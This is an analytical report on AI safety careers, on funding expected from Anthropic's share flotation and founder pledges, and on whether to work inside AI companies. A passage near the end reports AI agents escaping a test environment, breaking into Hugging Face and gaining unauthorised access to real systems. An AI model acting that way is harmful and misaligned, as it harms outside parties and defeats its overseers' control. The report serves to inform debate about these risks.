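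In August 2026, Anthropic reported a study in which AI agents mitigated ten alignment failures, where a model did not behave as intended. Many fellows do the same kind of work, running experiments and trying possible fixes, so the study supports the employers' prediction. But ten cases are too few to show how reliable such agents are across the field. Fixing a known failure is also different from noticing one that nobody has described, deciding whether it matters, or checking that the fix still works in unfamiliar situations. Anthropic sells AI models, so independent researchers should repeat the work before employers rely on it.

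The unsigned MATS analysis is a small example of what can go wrong when AI does more of the work. It contains 31 analyses, which would have taken a person a long time. But one summary says that application data explained less than 25 per cent of the variation in mentors' ratings, although two of the three figures directly above it are higher. Another says that alumni named better skills less often than connections or a stronger CV, although the table ranks skills first. A fairly junior person could catch such mistakes, but it takes someone more senior to decide whether they change what MATS should do.

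Faster research could reduce or increase the number of jobs. METR's central estimate was that AI had roughly doubled the rate of research progress at Anthropic. A team that can run twice as many experiments might hire fewer people to run them, but it might also pursue ideas that used to be too expensive, and need more people to choose the questions and check the answers. Resolution, for example, plans to automate some of its research but is still hiring.

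### Entering now or building judgement first

Some people conclude that newcomers should enter the field quickly, while employers still need people to run experiments. Those who start now also have more time to gain the judgement that employers expect to value later. A fellow who joins MATS in January 2027 and stays for a 12-month extension would finish in April 2028, near the start of the period when employers expect demand to fall. Someone who starts a four-year doctorate in autumn 2027 would finish in 2031, after that period ends.

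Newcomers have also done important research. Anthropic describes a fellows' project on subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through seemingly unrelated data. A model with a preference for owls produced sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers developed the same preference. Harmful traits spread this way too, even after careful filtering, but the effect occurred only when both models came from the same base model. Companies therefore have a reason to be careful about training new models on the output of old ones.

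Others conclude the opposite, that newcomers should spend less time on skills that AI may soon replace and concentrate on judgement from the start. They could practise choosing a question, predicting the result and explaining why an experiment might mislead, while AI tools do more of the coding. Newcomers can get some of this experience outside AI safety. The leaders who answered 80,000 Hours' survey recommended start-ups for learning operations and engineering and getting used to working quickly. They also urged people to publish their work, which lets employers see how they think.

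The disagreement depends largely on how people acquire judgement. If researchers develop it by running hundreds of experiments and discovering why most of them fail, someone who lets AI run all the experiments may never learn to spot a bad one. In that case, a junior job is valuable training even if AI could do much of the work. If people can learn just as well by directing AI agents and getting criticism of their decisions from an experienced researcher, they could become useful much sooner. Nobody has published a good test of this in AI safety.

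Employers also have a reason to train too few people. A senior researcher who spends a year teaching a junior gets less of their own work done, and the junior may leave for another organisation. Each employer would rather hire someone already trained elsewhere, but if they all wait, there will be fewer experienced researchers in 2030. Donors can reduce this problem by paying for longer fellowships and for mentors' time. This is a stronger reason to fund MATS's extension than to add more 12-week places.

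The value of such training depends on how soon AI can do the senior work too. Two years of training would be worthwhile if people are still choosing research directions in 2035, but not if AI systems have taken over most of that work by 2029. A job or fellowship in which newcomers make real decisions, get frequent criticism and use current AI tools would be useful in either case. Spending a year carrying out someone else's instructions is much riskier, even at a well-known organisation.

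By contrast, people who want to work in policy or operations may need only relevant experience and a short course. A former civil servant may need to learn about AI but already knows how a ministry makes decisions, so they may need much less training than a new graduate.

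## Whether wealth made in AI will fill the gap

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The company had priced them at $83, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion. By then it had promised 5 per cent of its shares to a fund for the public benefit, about half its employees had joined a scheme that matches their charitable gifts, and its seven founders had said they would give away 80 per cent of their own shares. At the price on 4 December, these promises were worth about $377 billion. One per cent of that would be twice what Manifund expected its listed funders to give to AI safety in 2026.

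### What the company and its staff have promised

Anthropic announced the Public Benefit Fund in October and describes "a structure that increases the stake as the company grows" in its summary. The fund's 5 per cent stake is nearly 850 million shares, according to UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*. The fund may receive another 2 per cent of the company each time Anthropic's value rises by half, starting when the share price passes $124.50. The shares closed at $126 on 4 December. The extra 2 per cent would be about 340 million shares, worth $43 billion at that price. However, the board can decide whether to add to the fund, and briefly passing the threshold may not be enough.

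The fund is a company that Anthropic wholly owns. The News International's *Anthropic pledges 5% of shares to new public benefit fund* reports that it can give money to nonprofits or directly to people who lose work to automation, but cannot pay for lobbying or political contributions. The plan needed shareholders' approval. UA.News describes the shares as already in the fund, but an Associated Press report carried by KSL after the flotation still described the transfer as planned.

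Accounts also differ on what the fund has done so far. UA.News calls $200 million for studying AI's effects on workers the fund's first commitment. But the Anthropic announcement quoted in Business Standard's *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to new 'public benefit' fund* (2026) refers to the $200 million as an earlier promise by the company. Neither account mentions a grant for AI safety.

Employees choose which charities receive their shares. Anthropic adds three shares for each share a longer-serving employee gives, and one for each share a newer employee gives. At $126 a share, a gift of 1,000 shares would bring a charity $504,000 from a longer-serving employee and $252,000 from a newer one. The matching gives employees a strong reason to keep their promises, because a longer-serving employee who holds on to $126,000 of shares could deprive a charity of $504,000.

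The founders have no such obligation. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, reports that Anthropic describes their pledge as voluntary and revocable in its stock market filing. A month later, Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, valued the pledge at $112 billion, up from Sataua's estimate of nearly $80 billion. The founders had pledged no more shares, but the share price had risen. Sataua valued their whole holding at $99 billion using the last private price of $58.90 a share, which implies about 1.7 billion shares. Eighty per cent of that is roughly 1.35 billion shares, worth $112 billion at the flotation price of $83.

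### How the $156 billion estimate works

TechCrunch puts the promised gifts at up to $156 billion, according to UA.News. This widely repeated estimate includes the fund, the employees' pledges and the company's match, but not the founders' pledge. Anthropic had reserved more than 550 million shares to match pledges that employees made before 30 September, according to UA.News's account of the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with American regulators on 26 October.

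The parts fit together as follows, at a share price of $95:

1. The fund's 850 million shares are worth about $81 billion.
2. The 550 million shares for matching are worth about $52 billion, or slightly more because the true number is above 550 million.
3. The employees' part depends on how many of those matching shares go to gifts at each rate. TechCrunch's figures fit a split in which 84 per cent of them, or 462 million, match gifts at three to one. Employees would have pledged a third as many, 154 million.
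4. The other 88 million shares match gifts at one to one, so employees would have pledged another 88 million.
5. That makes 242 million pledged shares, worth about $23 billion.

Employees would have pledged about $17 billion of shares if Anthropic matched every gift at three to one, and $52 billion if it matched every gift at one to one. The $23 billion estimate of pledged shares is therefore less certain than the value of the matching shares.

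The table recalculates each part at four prices, in billions of dollars. Rounding makes some totals differ slightly from the sum of the rows.

| | Shares | $73.85 (low on 25 November) | $83 (flotation) | $95 (press estimate) | $126 (close on 4 December) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public Benefit Fund | 850 million | 63 | 71 | 81 | 107 |
| Employees' pledges | 242 million | 18 | 20 | 23 | 30 |
| Company match | 550 million | 41 | 46 | 52 | 69 |
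| **Total in the press estimate** | **1.64 billion** | **121** | **136** | **156** | **207** |
| Founders' pledge | 1.35 billion | 100 | 112 | 128 | 170 |
| **Total with the founders** | **2.99 billion** | **221** | **248** | **284** | **377** |

These share counts roughly agree with Anthropic's statement that about 20 per cent of its shares will serve the public good. If 850 million shares are 5 per cent of the company, the promises cover nearly 18 per cent of it. However, the table counts some shares twice if any founders have made pledges through the matching scheme.

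The value of the promises has moved by billions of dollars a day. CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades* reports that the shares reached $115.10 on their first day and fell to $73.85 six days later. *Anthropic Aktie* (2026), from a German share-news site, reports that they recovered to $126. Anyone who had budgeted for a share of the $156 billion would have had to revise the figure twice in a fortnight.

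### When the money could arrive

Most Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away the bulk of their shares until spring 2027. A lock-up, which is an agreement not to sell for a set period after a flotation, covers nearly all shares that people owned beforehand. Anthropic's lock-up ends in stages, which an earlier article, also titled *Anthropic Aktie*, sets out:

| Date | Most shares that could become free to sell |
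|---|---|
| 19 November 2026 | 315 million |
| 15 December | 303 million |
| 5 January 2027 | 303 million |
| 19 January | 353 million |
| 2 February | 353 million |
| Two trading days after the 2026 results | 1.7 billion |
| After the results for the first quarter of 2027, or by 17 May at the latest | 3.0 billion |

Investors own many of these shares, so only some will ever go to charity. Press accounts disagree about who can sell before the 2026 results. Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow* describes the December release as being for investors who own less than 0.5 per cent of the company. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*, which uses an earlier version of the prospectus, includes current and former employees in that release.

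According to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*, Anthropic employees could sell 10 per cent of their shares at the IPO and can sell another 35 per cent after the first results. After that, they must agree in writing how many shares they will sell, at what price and on what date. Many will then have to wait 60 days before the first sale. An employee who decides in June 2027 to sell shares and fund a research group might therefore have no cash until August.

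The founders cannot sell most of their shares for 365 days, so most of their pledge is unlikely to turn into cash before late November 2027. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, sold 3.4 million shares in the flotation for about $280 million. If he applied his pledge to that sale, he would give away about $224 million, which would be an early sign that he takes the pledge seriously.

Even a completed gift may not pay anyone's salary for years. Anthropic works with companies such as Daffy that run donor-advised funds, which can hold money until the donor picks a charity. Daffy's chief executive, Adam Nash, who has a business reason to be optimistic, told the Associated Press that he expects people in AI to give quickly because they can already see its effects. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, also thinks fear and hope about AI should make these donors act sooner, but he knows of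 few technology executives who have "actually managed to empty the safe".

Existing donors may give more before the new money arrives. In July, Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell, which directs money to global health charities, to $1 billion, partly because it expected much more funding for such work. It has increased its AI safety grants for similar reasons. Some of what organisations are spending in 2026 therefore depends indirectly on Anthropic's success. If the new donors give less than Coefficient expects, the organisations that grew fastest could have to cut staff.

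### How much might go to AI safety

Anthropic's employees are more interested in AI safety than most newly rich people, but they also care about other causes. TechCrunch's interviews suggest that much of their giving will go to AI safety research and to groups connected with effective altruism, many of which work on global poverty and animal welfare. According to Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet*, the Financial Times counted more than 60 current and former employees who had pledged at least 10 per cent of their income through Giving What We Can. Anthropic has about 5,300 employees, so most of those with shares to give have made no such public pledge.

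Charities outside AI safety are preparing for the money too. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, found that some recipients lacked the mobile phones they needed to receive payments, so it has arranged to supply many more, at about $15 each. Wild Animal Initiative, which funds research on the welfare of wild animals, has met a couple of Anthropic employees and is building relationships with the advisers who plan donors' giving. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, says at least one founder also intends to give to Trump Accounts, a savings programme for American children.

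Advisers could considerably influence where new donors give, since few of these donors have time to study hundreds of organisations. Coefficient appointed Joe Huston in October to expand its advice to large donors, but AI safety is only one of about a dozen causes it supports. Because AI safety has so few experienced grantmakers, an AI company employee who wants a quick and well-researched choice may find it easier to give to global health.

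The employees' pledges and the match would be worth about $100 billion at $126 a share. The table shows how much of that might reach AI safety under three sets of assumptions, which are examples rather than forecasts.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the $100 billion that donors and Anthropic actually give | 25% | 50% | 80% |
| Part of those gifts that goes to AI safety | 10% | 20% | 40% |
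| Years over which charities receive it | 20 | 10 | 5 |
| Average for AI safety each year | $125 million | $1 billion | $6.4 billion |

The low case would add about 7 per cent to the $1.85 billion that Manifund expected for 2026. The middle case would add more than half, and the high case would more than quadruple the total. Varying three assumptions within ranges that seem reasonable therefore changes the estimated addition by a factor of about 50, without counting any further change in the share price.

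In May, Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe made a broader estimate that the leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year in intended giving. If 5 per cent of that went to AI safety, it would equal Manifund's expected total for 2026. But people who intend to give do not always do so.

Even the middle case would probably give established research organisations more than they could spend well in the first few years. It would help lobbying groups less, because the Public Benefit Fund cannot pay for lobbying and donor-advised funds rarely do. An employee can still sell shares, pay the tax and give cash to a lobbying group, but the group would need to persuade that employee directly.

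### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation already holds its wealth, so its grants do not depend on individuals keeping a pledge. It owns about a quarter of OpenAI, a stake worth around $220 billion when investors valued the company at $850 billion earlier in 2026. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the foundation promised $25 billion for work on health and AI resilience.

Its known plans for AI resilience are much smaller. In June it was finalising about $130 million in grants, roughly half of 1 per cent of the $25 billion. It has not published a list of grants, so outsiders cannot tell how much it has paid, who received the money or how much of it is for the safety of advanced AI. Manifund reports that the resilience programme also covers biological threats, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people. Some grants could therefore be very useful but not help with alignment,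 such as one to improve hospitals' defences against hackers.

The foundation also seems to have had few people to make grants. In August it described its resilience team as "still small". It had publicly named three members, including Dan Wattendorf, who joined in July to lead its biology work. Two senior vacancies, for a chief of staff and a director of formal methods (ways of proving mathematically how a system will behave), disappeared from its jobs page during the autumn. The foundation may have filled them or changed its plans.

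AI safety groups cannot apply to the foundation for money. An organisation that needs funding for 2027 would be unwise to count on the foundation unless the two are already discussing a grant. The foundation could change this quickly by publishing its grants and accepting applications. Spending even 1 per cent of a $220 billion stake on AI safety each year would provide $2.2 billion annually, more than all the funders in Manifund's table combined expected to give in 2026.

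### What happened to FTX's promised grants

AI safety organisations have planned around a technology fortune before. Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, supported effective altruism and promised to give away much of his wealth. FTX's charitable foundation launched the Future Fund in early 2022, and AI safety was one of its main causes. People left well-paid jobs to start or join organisations because they expected the money to last.

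FTX went bankrupt that November, after it emerged that the company had misused customers' deposits. A court later sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison for fraud. Organisations lost grants that the Future Fund had promised but not yet paid. Some that had received money had to return it, because the managers of a bankrupt company can reclaim certain payments to repay the people it owes. More people were working on AI safety than before the boom, and they now had to compete for grants from the remaining donors.

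Gifts of Anthropic shares should be safer in several ways. Anthropic sells products that customers use, and its revenue was about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, although it made an operating loss of $567 million. In Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, Jeff Kaufman, who works on biosecurity and has written about the coming donations, says that charities would not have to return gifts of legitimately earned shares if the AI industry collapsed. The money will also come from many people rather than one, so if a few employees break their promises, the others can still give.

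But those employees all own shares in the same company, so a fall in the share price would hurt them all at once. Suppose an employee promises a research group 24,000 shares, and the group hires staff expecting the gift to be worth $3 million. If the shares return to their November low before the transfer, the group will receive less than $1.8 million. It will be more than $1.2 million short, even though the donor kept the promise and nobody committed fraud.

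A charity can protect itself by waiting until it has the shares, selling them promptly and only then creating permanent jobs. That could leave it short of staff if the share price rises, but it would not have to dismiss people if the price falls. Keeping two years' spending in reserve, as MIRI aims to do, would also help. Groups that cannot wait could offer fixed-term contracts and state how much of their income depends on donations that have been promised but not received.

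Bankman-Fried was an early investor in Anthropic through FTX and its sister company, Alameda Research. FTX's managers later sold that stake to repay people who had lost money. Omidyar Network, a philanthropic investment group, bought just under 50,000 of the shares with the Ford Foundation and the Nathan Cummings Foundation. The stake outlasted FTX and gained value, but that did not help the organisations waiting for Future Fund grants.

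### Money from people who own AI companies

People who own shares in an AI company have a financial reason not to fund a campaign that would slow the company down. Selling the shares removes that reason, but former employees may still believe in the company's approach. Charities may also become less willing to criticise a company when they hope for donations from its employees.

Funders' interests can overlap closely with those of AI companies. Holden Karnofsky, for example, co-founded Coefficient Giving before joining Anthropic, and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. In a post that Transformer quotes, he favours getting companies to take "risk-reducing things that don't slow them down" more seriously. That description covers plenty of good research but excludes campaigns to halt advanced AI development. According to Transformer, PauseAI and MIRI are unlikely to receive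 much money from Anthropic shares. Holly Elmore, who heads PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her group because Coefficient serves Anthropic's interests.

Donations from AI company staff could give evaluators a conflict of interest. A safety policy Anthropic published in February 2026 calls for outside reviews of its claims by organisations with no financial interest in the company. Karnofsky has acknowledged that Anthropic employees could become major donors to the nonprofits best placed to do those reviews. Suppose an evaluator receives 40 per cent of its income from Anthropic staff who still own shares. If it found a serious danger in a new model, publishing the result could reduce both its donors' wealth and its own future income. METR refuses cash from AI companies, but that would not prevent this conflict unless it also refused large gifts from their employees.

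Some established funders have had financial ties to Anthropic for years. Jaan Tallinn led the company's $124 million investment round in 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and the organisation now called Macroscopic also took part. According to the Associated Press, Moskovitz and Cari Tuna moved their Anthropic shares into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit personally. A nonprofit that kept the shares would still have more to give away if Anthropic did well.

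Tallinn's and Moskovitz's grants show that owning AI shares does not prevent every donor from paying for opposition to AI companies. Tallinn invested in Anthropic and supports strict limits on AI. Moskovitz gave $10 million to MIRI, which wants countries to stop the race that Anthropic is part of. But both men are very rich and have thought about AI risk for years, so their giving is a poor guide to what thousands of current employees will do.

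Anthropic itself has also paid for a campaign in favour of AI laws. When it announced its first gift to Public First Action, Anthropic wrote that effective governance would mean more scrutiny of companies like itself. The group supports transparency rules, limits on chip exports and targeted regulation of AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks. Those laws could cost Anthropic money, but they would still let it build more capable models. The gift is weaker evidence that AI companies would pay for campaigns to stop them from doing so.

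Coefficient has a rule that it gives its shares in companies to the Against Malaria Foundation, which addresses one kind of conflict of interest. It expects these investments to total hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027, so it is giving up a considerable financial stake. The rule does not cover gifts from outside donors who own AI shares. As Coefficient takes on more of those donors, it will need to decide how much influence they have over its grants.

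The Astralis Foundation avoids the problem by refusing money from major AI companies and their employees. It also refuses money from governments and political parties active in AI policy. Transformer had named Astralis as a likely recipient of donations from Anthropic employees, but the foundation's policy rules these out. The policy should make it easier for Astralis to support oversight of AI companies, which it is considering as a new area of work. Its current grants mostly support other things, such as European law and AI safety in Asia. The $100 million it expected to raise and spend in 2026 is about 5 per cent of the giving in Manifund's table, and that share will shrink if Anthropic's employees give generously and Astralis does not find many more donors outside the industry.

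## Whether to work inside an AI company or outside

A job at an AI company can make someone rich enough to fund safety work for years, and it can let them do that work themselves. But by taking it, they may help the company build systems that nobody knows how to make safe. People who agree that AI could cause a catastrophe still disagree strongly about whether to take such a job.

The fullest published advice is 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, last substantially revised in August 2024), which concludes that "it's complicated". 80,000 Hours ran three surveys of people it considers experts. The article suggests considering jobs that aim directly at reducing catastrophic risks, such as alignment research, information security and writing the company's safety policies. It advises against most other jobs, from sales to research that makes models more powerful,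 unless the applicant trusts the company's leaders enough to want the whole company to succeed. Deciding whether to take one of the safety jobs is harder.

### The case for joining

Safety researchers inside a company can usually work with stronger models, more computing power and better-informed colleagues than they could elsewhere. Some of the work can only be done there. MATS found in interviews with employers that people cannot learn elsewhere how to build safety measures into a company's commercial models. A change that makes a model refuse more dangerous requests might also make it worse at writing code, following instructions or getting facts right, so engineers have to make the model safer without causing these other problems.

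Staff also have access to decision-makers, and one company's policy can spread to others. In 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it needs as its models become more capable. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within about a year, and 80,000 Hours thinks Anthropic's example influenced them.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had studied AI risk at Open Philanthropy since 2019, joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help write the document that describes how its Claude models should behave. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) gave a double-digit percentage chance that the kind of AI Anthropic builds will destroy humanity's future, and said he thought no company had an adequate plan to prevent this. He joined anyway because he thought it might be the best way for him to help.

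Carlsmith also considered the objection to his own job that better instructions will not help much if the main danger is a model that disobeys them. He replied that a model could also do great harm by following badly chosen instructions, and that the line between obeying and disobeying is often unclear. The document could also affect other risks, such as a model helping someone seize power.

Former AI company staff often find it easy to get another job or raise money for a start-up, and people listen to them. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* gives the example of an OpenAI whistleblower who testified to a US Senate committee, but it also warns that an AI disaster could damage the reputation of everyone who had worked at these companies.

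### The case against joining

The main argument against joining an AI company is that even safety work can speed up AI development. For example, researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback partly to make models easier to control. The technique, which trains a model to give answers that people prefer, also made models much more useful, and that attracted customers and investment. 80,000 Hours guesses that much alignment research still reduces risk overall, but acknowledges that people disagree about which research does.

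However, slowing one kind of AI progress does not always make AI development safer. If researchers delay better training methods while companies keep building data centres, someone who later discovers those methods could use them with far more computing power. Models might then improve very suddenly, leaving less time to study them. This possibility weakens the case against some research jobs, but not the case against working on larger models, which 80,000 Hours thinks speeds up AI the most.

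MIRI wants to halt the race to superintelligence, so it rejects AI companies' whole project, however good their intentions. Some people who share this view tell engineers never to work at a leading AI company, even on safety. They argue that most safety research there either improves the next product or makes it seem acceptable to continue, and doesn't solve the problems that would matter for superintelligence.

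Carlsmith agrees that the world needs a way to restrain AI development, but thinks people should also learn how to make advanced systems safe. Otherwise a pause might end with researchers no better prepared than before. He also argues that companies can help bring about restraint by sharing evidence of danger and supporting regulation. The strength of his case depends on whether alignment research can succeed in the time available. Someone who thinks it has almost no chance will see little benefit to offset the harm of speeding up AI.

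Safety staff may also make a company look more responsible than it is. OpenAI promised its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI much more capable than humans, 20 per cent of its computing power. Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, resigned in May 2024, complaining that the team had been "struggling for compute". OpenAI closed the team that week, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. The promise attracted researchers and good publicity, but the team could not make OpenAI keep it.

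Some people hope that working inside an AI company will let them warn the public if they see something dangerous. Opponents doubt that many would get the chance, because companies can restrict their most sensitive information to a few senior staff. A known whistleblower is also unlikely to see such information again, so an employee has to decide when to use what may be their only chance to speak out. The danger may grow gradually, without any single event that would convince outsiders.

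Pay can make it harder to leave an AI company. Companies often award shares over several years, so an employee who resigns early gives up part of them. Shares also give staff a reason to want the company to grow. Carlsmith planned to keep his spending low enough that he could comfortably leave Anthropic even if his shares lost value. He and the company agreed that he could write about AI without its approval, except about his own work there. He still expected social pressure and lack of time to limit what he said.

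Shaya Zarkesh, who led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic, left in about August 2026. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) describes how hard it was to consider that work he was proud of might have made the world worse. He did not realise how much this had affected his thinking until he left. Other employees may judge Anthropic more accurately than he did, but his experience is a reason for staff to keep talking to people whose income does not depend on the company.

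Companies also hire people whom nonprofits and governments need. Carlsmith accepted that Anthropic already employed too many of the field's safety researchers and that he was adding to the problem. Coefficient Giving thinks many people at the leading companies could do more good by starting their own projects. Because it wants to fund such projects, it has an interest in persuading these people to leave, but it also has a lot of money to offer them.

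### Whether a safety-minded company lowers the risk

Carlsmith thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm. It can study the most capable models, publish what it learns, set an example for competitors and support good laws. A world without Anthropic seems worse to him, but he admits the comparison is difficult, partly because Anthropic's staff would all be doing something else. He is also wary of expecting the company to do the right thing when that would cripple its business.

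Zarkesh came to doubt that Anthropic does more good than harm. He believes its leaders sincerely care about safety, but he thinks this is part of the problem. If they trust themselves more than their competitors, they have a moral reason to stay ahead and can justify weakening a safety rule that might make them fall behind. They also have a reason to keep believing the worst of those competitors, because their case for racing depends on it, and this makes it harder to agree on a joint slowdown.

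He says Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do research that made models more capable, then aimed to stay near the leading companies without speeding them up. Later, he says, it came to favour progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. He thinks this shift pushed OpenAI and Google to move faster, and helped Chinese companies that trained their models on the outputs of Anthropic's.

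Neither man can show what would have happened without Anthropic. Carlsmith wrote before he started working there, and before most of the events that troubled Zarkesh. Zarkesh had seen the company from inside, but he led one team and gives no evidence of how much Anthropic sped up AI progress.

Anthropic's response to a proposal that AI companies slow down together could be a better test of Carlsmith's and Zarkesh's views. OpenAI has published figures on how well its base models predict text, which companies normally keep secret. If all the leading companies did the same, they could agree to limit how fast those figures improve. Zarkesh thinks publishing the figures was an act of good faith, although he admits that such a limit might suit OpenAI and that the figures are only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is. Carlsmith's view would look much stronger if Anthropic accepted a workable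 limit that put it at a disadvantage, and Zarkesh's would if Anthropic found a reason to reject every such proposal.

Whether an AI company does harm overall matters less for some jobs than for others. Carlsmith thinks a person can do good at a company that does harm overall, and 80,000 Hours gives security as an example. Stopping thieves from copying a dangerous model is useful even if the company should never have built it. The value of a communications job depends almost entirely on whether the company deserves support.

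### How easily an employer would replace someone

80,000 Hours finds it unconvincing to defend joining an AI company on the grounds that it would otherwise hire somebody else. A job offer suggests that the company expects the person to do better work than its next choice, so if the work is harmful, they will probably do more harm than that candidate would. High pay and rapid hiring also suggest that the companies are short of good people, in which case one more recruit increases the total work done.

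The same reasoning applies to safety jobs, where someone who is easy to replace adds less by taking the job. The example below assumes that a researcher would do 12 units of useful work a year at a company, which has better models and more computing power, and 8 at an independent evaluator.

| Employer | Work the researcher would do | Work the employer would get without them | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
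| Company with a good second choice | 12 | 10 | 2 |
| Evaluator with a good second choice | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Evaluator that would leave the post empty | 8 | 0 | 8 |

The researcher would do more work at the company but make four times as much difference at an evaluator that could find nobody else. The table leaves out what the second-choice candidate would do instead, which could be just as useful. Because nobody knows this in advance, 80,000 Hours thinks replaceability is usually too hard to estimate to be an important factor. An applicant can at least ask each employer whether it would otherwise leave the post empty.

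It is also inconsistent to assume that anyone could do the harmful part of a job but nobody else could do the useful part. Someone who assumes both needs a reason to treat the two parts differently, such as knowledge of AI safety that the company's other candidates lack.

### Whether safety staff changed decisions in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and removed what The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) describes as a pledge to halt development if it could not control its models' risks. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Someone who had joined because of the pledge could no longer rely on it. The change doesn't show that managers overruled the safety staff, some of whom may have supported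 it. Carlsmith had warned three months earlier that companies could revise such voluntary policies as competition grew.

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research, also resigned in February. He told colleagues that staff "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". His letter is poor evidence about any particular decision because it gave almost no details, as Landymore points out in *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*.

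In July, employees of several leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support a way of deliberately pacing AI development. The National's *'AI could kill us all'* (2026) puts the number of signatories at more than 1,100, while Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (2026) puts it at more than 1,300. Either count is good evidence that many staff were worried. But because the letter was addressed to the government, they could sign without asking their own employer to slow down alone.

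That same month, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its own models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Both companies paused some training or testing. Nolan thinks the pauses were partly a response to growing concern among staff. But the companies also had to stop their models from attacking anyone else and were preparing to sell shares to the public, so they might have paused even without the letter.

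The pauses did not stop them from building more powerful systems. On 28 August OpenAI began training a model it described as much more capable than Astra, its best public model at the time. Anthropic made larger concessions. According to Zarkesh, it delayed its next major training run, moved many researchers from improving models to safety and let outside evaluators work inside the company. These concessions are the best evidence that concern about safety can change expensive decisions, especially since the account comes from a critic. But he does not say how long the delay lasted or whether safety staff caused it. He also mentions a decision that went the other way, when Anthropic abandoned a plan to stop offering zero data retention, under which it does not store business customers' data.

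Staff at Google DeepMind had less success. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, gathered more than 250 employees behind a petition and sent DeepMind's leaders a 25-page alternative to a deal with the Pentagon. He resigned in July after Google signed a deal that he thought lacked binding limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Google says it still opposes domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without proper human oversight, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Has Been Very Bad For The World* (2026). But a military contract involves different people and pressures from a decision to delay a model, so this case doesn't show that staff have equally little influence over such delays.

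Jacob Coxon, who had helped train models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". The Times of Israel's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about dangers of AI development* (2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Two Anthropic team leaders, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly agreed with parts of what he wrote. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10 per cent. Marks wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

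Their replies suggest that Anthropic's staff can disagree with the company in public. The replies also show that concern among senior people is not enough to stop the company. Marks explained that companies continue because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that week that the company might slow down, perhaps together with others, according to Mint's *Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon quits over AI safety*. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called for slower development the day before Coxon resigned, so the resignation may have added to existing pressure.

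In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He says OpenAI told him, without giving details, that it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR. According to the Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think.

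OpenAI denied this. In a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said the three had broken rules on sensitive information and that its investigation had found more than their public letter described. It did not publish the evidence, so outsiders cannot tell who is right. Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* reports that the researchers feared the dismissals would discourage others from speaking up, which could happen whatever OpenAI's reasons were. Drudge Retort's *AI Safety Employee Quits, Calls for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) reports that David Robinson, another employee who worked on safety, left at about the same time because he thought OpenAI was not taking enough care.

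Staff can only influence decisions they know about. Late in 2026 it emerged that Anthropic had been privately circulating a draft federal law on AI. Wiblin explains in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that, under the draft, the government could stop a dangerous training run only if the commerce secretary convinced a particular federal court that the risk was imminent, and any order would expire after 45 days. The draft would also have cancelled much of the state legislation on AI safety.

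Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for 80,000 Hours, complains that the secrecy made it very hard for Anthropic's staff to object. After public criticism, Anthropic said it would rewrite the part that overrides state laws, though Wiblin thought the proposed changes were too small. Outside critics seem to have won a concession that staff had little chance to seek.

Wiblin still thinks staff have considerable power, because companies are afraid of losing them. In November 2023, for example, 95 per cent of OpenAI's employees signed a letter demanding that the board resign and bring back Altman, whom it had just dismissed. They got him back, though several of the company's most safety-minded researchers had not signed. Employees who act together can change a company's direction, but they will not necessarily make it more cautious.

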